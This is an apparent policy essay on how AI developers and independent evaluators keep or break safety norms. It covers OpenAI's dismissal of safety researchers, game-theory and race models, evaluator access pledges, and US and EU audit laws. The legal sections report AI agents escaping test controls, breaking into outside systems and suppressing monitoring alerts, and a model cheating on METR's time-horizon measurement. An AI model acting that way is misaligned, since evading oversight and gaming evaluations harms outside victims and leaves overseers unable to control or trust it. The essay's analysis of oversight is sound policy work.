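METR may know more than any other outsider about what Korbak told its investigators, but it was poorly placed to act as a witness because it had a duty to protect OpenAI's secrets and was seeking further access. It has since hired Greenblatt, so it now also has an interest in his reputation. METR and Redwood both said they take confidentiality seriously, but these statements of policy don't establish what particular people shared with each other.

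An arbitrator could have read OpenAI's investigation file in private, asked Balesni's managers whether they had approved his contact with Greenblatt, and compared the case with others. They could then have announced whether the researchers broke a rule and whether the penalty was normal, without revealing anything about Astra. Bernstein's diamond dealers had a roughly similar procedure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents. That proposal doesn't cover disputes between a developer and its staff.

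Without such a finding, people judged the case by OpenAI's past. Mowshowitz observed in thezvi that most outsiders who discussed it believed the researchers. One reason was that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner explicitly what he had done wrong, and that this made the company look worse. He suggests the experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the later case, which would mean that criticism led the company to explain less.

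OpenAI's silence is hardest on the staff who remain. In Shasta County everybody knew whose cattle had strayed and what the owner should have done. An OpenAI researcher who wants to answer an evaluator's question can't tell whether her former colleagues went wrong by using Signal, by talking too often or by holding unpopular opinions, so the safest course is to avoid all three. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties. This is evidence from one side of the dispute. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations, and both accounts could be true of different people.

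In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations. They also asked it to honour its promise to embed evaluators and to keep its models' reasoning monitorable. The company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Its November agreements contain clearer rules, such as lists of approved staff, but all three researchers objected that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the dismissals attracted lawmakers' attention. No settlement, court ruling or independent finding appears to have followed.

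### Does a bad reputation cost a developer anything?

Reputation can enforce a norm only if someone sees the breach and has a reason to act on it. Customers see a model's price and the quality of its answers, but they don't learn that an evaluator had four days to test the model instead of five unless the evaluator tells them. Even then, most would probably buy it. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI lost significant business over its treatment of evaluators or the three dismissals.

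Business partners are better informed, but they may not stay away for long. In August 2026 OpenAI cited xAI's breaches as a reason not to supply SpaceX, but in December it signed a new agreement with SpaceX. The merchants Greif studied supposedly shunned a cheat until he had paid compensation. OpenAI announced stronger protections but did not announce any compensation for the earlier breaches.

Investors may even push companies to put protecting secrets ahead of careful safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors can see why a leaked model design would reduce a company's value, while a rushed safety test does no visible damage until something goes wrong. Investors might well have been reassured to hear that OpenAI had dismissed three people over sensitive information.

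Employees have the most power over a developer's conduct, because a few hundred people with rare skills can leave for a competitor. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. But they were defending their chief executive and had a financial interest in his return. No comparable number has threatened to leave over an evaluator's access. Employees who own shares would risk their own money by doing so, and those who fear dismissal may say nothing.

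Evaluators have far more to lose than developers do. A developer that loses one evaluator can bring in another, and OpenAI named four assessors in November. METR's main weakness is that it depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but it can't buy that access. If several developers came to believe, even wrongly, that METR leaked secrets, it would be left testing public models, and it couldn't disprove the accusation without showing people confidential messages.

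An evaluator also needs the trust of readers, who may think less of it for keeping a developer's secrets. METR would have had difficulty pleasing both OpenAI and its readers. By declining to comment on the dismissals, it protected its standing with OpenAI but gave up the chance to defend someone who had worked closely with its investigators.

Even so, suspicion did not end METR's access. Balesni and Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR after METR hired Greenblatt. Perhaps OpenAI never thought METR had done anything wrong. The researchers' letter may also have helped, because it had publicly predicted that OpenAI would break with METR, and doing so would have appeared to confirm their account.

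## When does it pay to keep the norms, and when to break them?

Whether a developer gains by keeping a norm depends largely on how long it expects to deal with the same rivals and how likely they are to catch it cheating. Game theory, which studies choices where each side's best move depends on what the other does, can show how much both matter.

### A model with two developers

Suppose two developers share a norm of promptly telling the public when their models have harmed outsiders, as Anthropic did in July 2026. Each quarter, each developer either keeps the norm or breaks it by staying quiet. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each developer does on revenue, reputation and safety combined.

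| | B honours the norm | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A honours the norm | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A breaks it | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both developers follow the norm, people trust them both and each learns from the other's accidents, so each gets R = 3. A developer that keeps quiet while its rival discloses its accidents looks safer than it is and wins customers, so it gets T = 5 and the rival gets S = 0. If both keep quiet, people trust neither, and each gets P = 1.

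If the developers met only once, they would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would do better by breaking the norm whatever the other did, so both would break it and get 1, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

When they meet every quarter, each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose each honours the norm until it detects a breach, then breaks it for good. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer gives to the next period compared with this one, and let *q* be the chance that its rival detects a breach in the period when it happens. A developer that always honours the norm gets

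R + *d*R + *d*²R + … = R / (1 − *d*)

A developer that breaks the norm once gets T immediately. With probability *q* the rival notices, and both get P from then on. Otherwise they continue as before. The total is

T + *d*[*q*P + (1 − *q*)R] / (1 − *d*)

Honouring the norm pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*dq*(R − P) ≥ (1 − *d*)(T − R)

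and therefore

*d* ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + *q*(R − P))

Whoever breaks the norm gains T − R once but, if caught, loses R − P in every later period. The same condition applies to a developer that plans to keep cheating until its rival notices.

With the numbers above, T − R and R − P are both 2. If the rival detects every breach, *d* must be at least 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. If it detects only one in four, *d* must be at least 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. For a developer with *d* = 0.6, honouring the norm is worth 7.5 in total. Breaking it once is worth 6.5 if detection is certain but 8.75 if *q* is 0.25, so the developer would honour the norm in the first case and break it in the second.

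Disclosure rules matter because they raise *q*. A rival is more likely to learn of a breach if evaluators can publish without approval, or at least say what a developer withheld. Letting companies leave an assessment silently, as METR did in its spring pilot, lowers *q*. Frequent reporting also helps, because developers give less weight to later consequences. If a developer gives the next quarter a weight of 0.8, it gives a quarter one year away a weight of only about 0.4 (0.8⁴), so a reliable quarterly check would deter it from breaking the norms but a reliable annual one would not.

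The weight *d* also includes the chance that the race will continue into the next period. The race ends when one company gets so far ahead that its rivals' reactions no longer matter to it. If a developer discounts the future by 2 per cent a quarter and sees a 5 per cent chance that the race will end within the quarter, *d* is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93. If it sees a 50 per cent chance, *d* falls to 0.49, and the developer does better by breaking the norm even if detection is certain.

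It is unclear whether AI development will ever have such an end. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, which would keep *d* high, but that very rapid progress would make it more like a single encounter. Some developers may already see it that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examines the prospectus Anthropic published in October to sell shares. On his reading, Anthropic's core plan is for AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this has less reason to care about its reputation in five years.

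### What the model leaves out

The model has two equal players, but several companies build frontier AI and others are close behind. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, lag closed ones by about four months on average, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If the leading developers adopted a norm that delayed each release by six months, companies outside the agreement might overtake them.

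The payoffs are also fixed, but a real developer's temptation grows just before a big release. If *T* rises from 5 to 9, the required *d* goes up from 0.5 to 0.75 with certain detection, and from 0.8 to 0.92 with *q* = 0.25. A developer could keep a norm for years and then break it in the quarter when it mattered most.

Nobody in the model makes a mistaken accusation. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each quarter that one of two honest developers wrongly concludes the other has cheated. The chance that their cooperation survives five years is 0.95²⁰, about 36 per cent. Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness because it can stop a misunderstanding from starting a cycle of distrust. But a developer that forgives too readily gives others less reason not to cheat.

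Real breaches are also less clear-cut. A company can partly follow a norm, or break it without meaning to, as OpenAI arguably did when it missed the early signs of the Hugging Face attack.

Finally, the public isn't a player in this game. If one developer hides an accident, the public is worse off, and it is harmed again if the other retaliates by hiding its own. The same condition on *d* would support a norm of never mentioning each other's accidents, if that suited both companies. Askell and colleagues observe that a price war is also a failure of cooperation, but one that benefits customers, which is why antitrust law exists.

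### When each side would rather cooperate

A developer may prefer to honour a norm as long as its rival does, even without the threat of retaliation, perhaps because its staff care about the consequences or because it fears an accident more than it wants the rival's customers. For example, mutual honesty might be worth 4 and cheating an honest rival only 3, with the other payoffs unchanged. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

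A developer now does best by being honest if its rival is honest, but still does best by staying silent if its rival is silent, so the outcome depends on trust. If a developer puts the chance that its rival will honour the norm at *p*, honouring it is worth 4*p* and breaking it is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Honouring it is at least as good as breaking it if *p* is at least 0.5. If S, the value of being the only honest company, were −3 instead of 0, *p* would have to be at least 0.8.

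Repetition can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt. With the original payoffs, *d* = 0.8 and certain detection, a developer that honours the norm until it sees a breach gets 15 in total against a rival that does the same, and 4 against one that always cheats. A developer that always cheats gets 9 against the first rival and 5 against the second. Starting honestly is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting an honest rival is at least one in seven. If the chance of detection, *q*, is only 0.25, the developer would have to be certain that its rival is honest.

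Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators on its own, but to slowing down only if the whole industry does. A company in a Stag Hunt would make that conditional promise, but so could a company in a Prisoner's Dilemma, since the promise requires nothing of it until everyone else agrees.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a quantity in the models above. The examples come from dealings between developers in 2025 and 2026.

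| Factor | In the models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher *p* | OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models as agreed |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn one another about jailbreaks |
| Low exposure | Higher S | A developer that admits evaluators loses little if its rivals don't |
| Low advantage | Lower T | Journalists expose a developer that kept an incident quiet |
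| Shared downside | Lower P | A serious accident at one company damages all of them |

Anthropic describes the last factor in its prospectus. According to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, it warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models weren't involved. If this fear lowers P from 1 to −1, the required *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.33 with certain detection, and from 0.8 to 0.67 with *q* = 0.25.

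A developer that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and distrust spreads the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder, because a company just behind the leader can gain a lot by cutting corners. In 2018 OpenAI tried to reduce this danger by promising to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

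### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that takes place only once, so no team can earn a reputation. In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

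Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two balance when

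*s* = µ / (*en*)

or, if that is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more.

The surprising result concerns information. The group's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
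| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams have full information, the leader sets its safety level according to the size of its lead, so it takes few precautions when a rival is close. At *e* = 1, for example, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of only 0.3.

Ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, but knowing every team's capability can be better than knowing only one's own. In the last race, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, a leader takes full precautions if it can see that it is 0.5 ahead. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to do the same, and no team in that race has more than 0.5.

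### Information about progress and information about conduct

The two models seem to conflict because they concern different kinds of information. Detection makes the repeated game safer because a developer that learns whether its rival kept a promise can reward or punish it. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a developer may hurry if it learns how close its rival is to a breakthrough. Rules should therefore require as much disclosure as possible about conduct, but be more careful about disclosing progress.

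In practice the two are hard to separate. METR published an estimate on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR had received Anthropic's internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed its employees. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

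Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that explaining what caused the acceleration is commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

This was probably a reasonable compromise, but it didn't remove the problem the race model describes. Knowing that Anthropic sped up may be enough to make rivals hurry, even though they don't know how it did so. But without the estimate, the public would not have known that Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic broke no pledge, because it had not promised to slow down alone, but a rival might still hesitate to trust it.

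Evaluators offer a partial solution because they can study confidential evidence and publish only their conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives this as its reason for admitting them. An evaluator could confirm that a developer reported every serious incident on time without revealing anything about its next model. This works less well when the danger being assessed is the speed of progress itself.

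### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei pledged to embed evaluators, Altman matched the pledge the same day, and most of the largest American technology companies soon supported the idea, as CNBC reported. This is roughly what the five factors predict. The pledge exposed OpenAI to little risk because the company had not yet agreed to any terms, and refusing would have made it look less careful than its closest rival.

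However, the speed is weak evidence that the companies would keep a norm that required sacrifices, because neither had made any. Both were also under the same pressure after the summer's incidents and might have acted independently, though the same-day reply suggests that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

The terms are a better test. Anthropic had begun to soften its position before Reuters made the negotiations public, and it gave up its veto over METR in mid-October. OpenAI then had a month to match those terms but agreed to narrower ones.

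A developer following the strategy in the repeated game would have responded by restricting its own evaluators. Anthropic has not publicly done so. One reason may be that "employee-like access" has no agreed definition, so it is hard to say when a company has breached the pledge. Askell and colleagues warn that unclear agreements leave no clear point at which to respond. Anthropic may also think it is worth giving METR access whatever OpenAI does, because this reassures customers and staff. If so, its commitment is firmer than the model assumes, but OpenAI has less to fear from falling short. A few weeks is also a short time to judge by.

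### Do share offerings make the norms weaker?

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, more than three months before Amodei's pledge (Anthropic, 2026). It was therefore preparing to sell shares when it promised to admit evaluators and gave up its veto over METR. The offering did not prevent either step, and Anthropic may even have taken them partly to reassure investors.

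But the prospectus also contains good evidence of the temptation to cut corners. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic states that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. By 30 September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It earned more than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue from models less than six months old, so even a short delay for safety could be expensive. Hürriyet Daily News quotes Anthropic's warning that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" without similar limits. In the model's terms, Anthropic is telling investors that T is high and S is low.

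A public offering can also raise *q*, because a company must tell investors what might go wrong. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But investors and the public need different information. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for them. A long list of risks also doesn't show whether a company gave its last evaluator enough time.

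The effect on *d* could be positive or negative. Shareholders who watch quarterly results may make a company less patient, but a share price also depends on profits many years ahead. New investors may not have much influence at Anthropic, where Mowshowitz expects a special class of shares to keep the founders largely in control.

### Can competition make developers safer?

Competition can support the norms as well as threaten them. If customers prefer safe products and can recognise them, a careful developer can charge more and an unsafe one loses sales. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist John Strand makes a related argument that models that might go rogue are a business risk, so oversight helps a company stay in business. On this view, a developer would keep many of the norms even if its rivals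 broke them.

Developers have copied one another's safety promises before. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise to hold back models it judged too dangerous until it had suitable safeguards. Other leading companies adopted similar policies, although no law required them to, and this reduced the risk Anthropic had taken by going first.

Copying the policy was easier than keeping every promise in it. Anthropic's safeguards come in numbered levels, and in 2023 it promised to define the fourth level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the current policy no longer contained the full definition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the current one specified which abilities would require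 the fourth level. But the policy lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised. The main changelog on its website didn't mention that it had dropped the commitment, though a linked document did.

Competition therefore seems to reward promises that customers and journalists notice, and gives developers less reason to keep the ones that few people check. A company can gain more by appearing safe than by being safe if buyers can't distinguish the two. Independent evaluators can help buyers tell the difference, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

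It is also uncertain how much buyers care about safety. On Vercel, a platform that lets software developers choose among many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so many customers will pay extra for Claude, but the reason may just as well be better code as safety.

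## What has the law begun to add?

Under private norms alone, no developer has to admit an evaluator, no authority has defined what makes an evaluator independent, people who speak out have little protection, and no outside body settles disputes. By late November 2026 lawmakers had begun to fill some of these gaps, though several of the main American rules don't take effect until 2028 or 2029.

| Measure | Duty to admit evaluators | Standard of independence | Protection from retaliation | Body that decides disputes |
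|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, backed by the AI Act | Yes, for companies that signed, with two exceptions | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | Yes, for selected evaluators who follow set rules | The Commission can investigate and fine developers, but evaluators can't demand a ruling |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Developers' safety staff only | No; the attorney general enforces it |
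| California, SB 813 | No | State criteria due by 2028 | No | A state agency can remove a verifier's official status |
| California, AB 1405 | No | Detailed rules from 2029 | Auditors' staff, against the auditor | A state agency can strike an auditor off its register |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 | No financial interest, no pay tied to results | Developers' employees | No; the attorney general enforces it |
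| New York, RAISE Act | No | No | Left to general employment law | No; the state enforces it |
| White House Accord | A voluntary promise | Only the word "independent" | No | No |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but lets them do the testing themselves. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

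Under that chapter, a developer must test its model and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The second exception is reasonable because evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers poor terms is more likely to qualify for it. The Code mostly requires evaluators' access to be "adequate" or "appropriate", so the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

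The Code gives independent researchers more than any American measure does. After release, a signatory must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them legally or technically, which presumably rules out suspending their accounts as well as suing them. In return, they must protect users' data, make no threats and follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This resembles the safe harbor Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024. But the developer selects the evaluators under criteria it publishes, so someone who tests a model uninvited gets no protection.

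Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evaluator that received four days' access instead of five could report this to the Commission, but has no right to a decision on the matter.

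### California's three laws

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but the law does not require them to involve any.

The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR's investigators would probably not be protected, even if everything he says about his dismissal from OpenAI is true.

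In September 2026 California added two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge developers market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. They must reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing organisations that have a conflict of interest, misrepresent themselves or have poor cybersecurity.

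No developer has to hire one of these organisations. An early version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to do so, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, which seems wise while nobody knows how reliable a certificate is.

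AB 1405 has the most detailed independence rules. From 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls meet California law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors whose financial, business, employment or other ties to the company could reasonably be thought to compromise their judgement. An ordinary fee doesn't count. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or seek a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who held a responsible position at the company in the area under audit must wait 12 months after leaving before auditing it.

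Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would be hard to fit within these rules, since the two run a business together to promote Claude. But the rules cover only audits of compliance with state law, so Accenture's Faculty could probably keep testing Claude for other purposes. Legislators also removed a rule from an earlier draft that would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. Auditors can therefore audit a company they hope to work for, as long as they don't ask for a job until the audit is over.

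The audit report must describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If SecureBio's test of Astra had been such an audit, its report would have had to mention a missing day that affected the evidence. However, the report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Under AB 1405, auditors also may not stop their staff from reporting violations to the state or punish them for doing so. Members of the public can report misconduct too, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond. This is close to the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues wanted, but the agency can discipline only auditors, and they have no equivalent place to complain if a developer cuts their access short.

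### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must write a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explaining each failure. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

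Lawyers who have written about the audit describe its scope differently. Levi and colleagues say it covers all of the company's obligations under the act. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes an audit of the safety framework alone. If the audit covers only the framework, an auditor might not check whether the company reported a serious incident within the required 72 hours.

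The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, including models that get around oversight. An auditor would therefore have grounds to ask about a model long before its release, as Apollo Research wants evaluators to do. But a compliance audit checks whether the company followed its framework rather than evaluating the model, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

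Morrison Foerster reports that under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did, so the auditor has an incentive to be lenient in order to be hired again. No provision described in the summaries of the law removes that incentive. Assigning auditors at random or re-checking their work could reduce it.

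The fines are also too small to be much of a threat on their own to a company with $500 million in revenue. A first violation, such as failing to arrange an audit, can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first one might save money, though it would probably lose more from the publicity, and repeated refusals would cost more.

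Illinois also forbids rules and contracts that stop certain employees from disclosing violations, and requires companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definitions as the California and Illinois laws and has the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents as Illinois. The RAISE Act does not require an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

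### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from all of these. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the passage on outsiders, who are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

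The words "as intended" limit the task considerably. A monitor designed to read 1 per cent of an agent's actions is operating as intended when it does so. An evaluator with this brief could report that everything worked without asking whether it was enough.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method. The accord also doesn't specify how much access the evaluator gets, who pays, what the evaluator may publish or what happens if the company ends the work early. It does require evaluators' reports to reach the board, which partly meets the demands of the evaluators' open letter, but it doesn't promise the unfiltered access to the board that the letter's signatories wanted.

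Nobody could take a company to court merely for ignoring the accord. It is not a statute or a regulation, it sets no penalty, and it gives no agency power over the companies. It would be hard to treat as a contract, since the government promises nothing definite in return and evaluators are not parties to it. When reporters asked whether it was binding, Trump called it "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

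### The federal inquiry and the California suit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 for unfair or deceptive practices. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites an Axios report that other organisations will receive demands later. If evaluators are among them, their NDAs would give them little basis for refusing, since even OpenAI's template allows disclosures the law requires. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

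California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, of which he counts at least 80. He alleges that OpenAI became a public nuisance by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled the public about its precautions. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his office says OpenAI assured people its experiments ran under strict controls and constant oversight while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he describes, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

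OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab". It says it has strengthened its safeguards, notified the organisations affected and published both a technical report and an independent one. The complaint about being singled out is fair, since other developers' models did break into outside systems. But it is not a defence against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own tests. The independent report will not help much either, because OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood kept them from assessing how well its safeguards worked, which is a central issue in the case.

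The suit could also affect how much developers disclose. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A cautious lawyer at another developer might conclude that it is safer not to write such reports. But Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and "self-serving blog posts", so withholding information is also risky. Courts could encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for developers that disclose promptly.

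### Can a company be punished for breaking a voluntary promise?

Breaking a promise can be illegal if the promise misled people about something that mattered to them. The FTC has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceptive. It usually starts with an order, and heavy fines follow if the company disobeys. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating such an order. The FTC could treat safety promises similarly, and California's suit makes much the same argument under state law.

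Some promises are much easier to enforce this way than others. A court can check a statement that tests run under constant oversight against the company's records, because it describes the present. Sam Altman's pledge of "employee-like access" for evaluators would be harder to enforce because it concerned the future and used a term with no agreed meaning. A lawyer would also struggle to show that many customers chose ChatGPT because of it. SecureBio would have to rely on its contract to enforce OpenAI's agreement to give it five days, because that agreement was not a statement to the public.

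A victory for California might therefore lead developers to make vaguer promises. The nuisance claim would not have this effect, because it concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, regardless of what it had said about them. If California won on that claim, the court could order specific precautions and hold OpenAI in contempt if it ignored them.

The safety frameworks offer a more direct route, because California already requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and Illinois will from 2028. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework, cutting off that access could break the law. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but in Illinois it would have to publish any important change within 30 days and explain why it made it. Developers may respond by keeping such promises out of their frameworks, so an evaluator should ask for its terms to be included.

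### Would compulsory audits fix immature methods in place?

Supporters of compulsory audits compare them with audits of company accounts. At a hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to a summary by Citizen Portal. Another argument, suggested by the game-theory models, is that a careful developer loses less to its rivals by having an audit if every large developer has to pay for one, and that regular published reports make cheating easier to detect. Compulsory audits would also give evaluators steady work, so they could hire and train people.

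The California Chamber of Commerce told the same hearing that AB 1405 was premature because the field lacks objective standards, and that inconsistent audits would "breed distrust". BSA, a software industry group, raised a related objection, that California should build on national and international standards still in development (MLex, 2026). Both groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but evaluators also say that standards are lacking. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but barely exist for judging whether a model is deceiving its developer.

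Measurements that look precise can depend on a disputed choice. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for example, depended on whether cheating counted as failure. A law that required this measurement would have to specify one method, and developers might then train their models to do well on it. Auditors who feared liability would have little reason to try a better method.

Auditors may also drift towards what is easy to check, such as whether a company held its monthly safety meeting, and away from harder questions, such as whether its monitors would catch a dishonest agent. AB 1405 could encourage this, because licensed accountants satisfy its independence rules by following their own profession's standards. Large accounting firms could therefore enter the market easily, and they are better at examining records than at attacking models.

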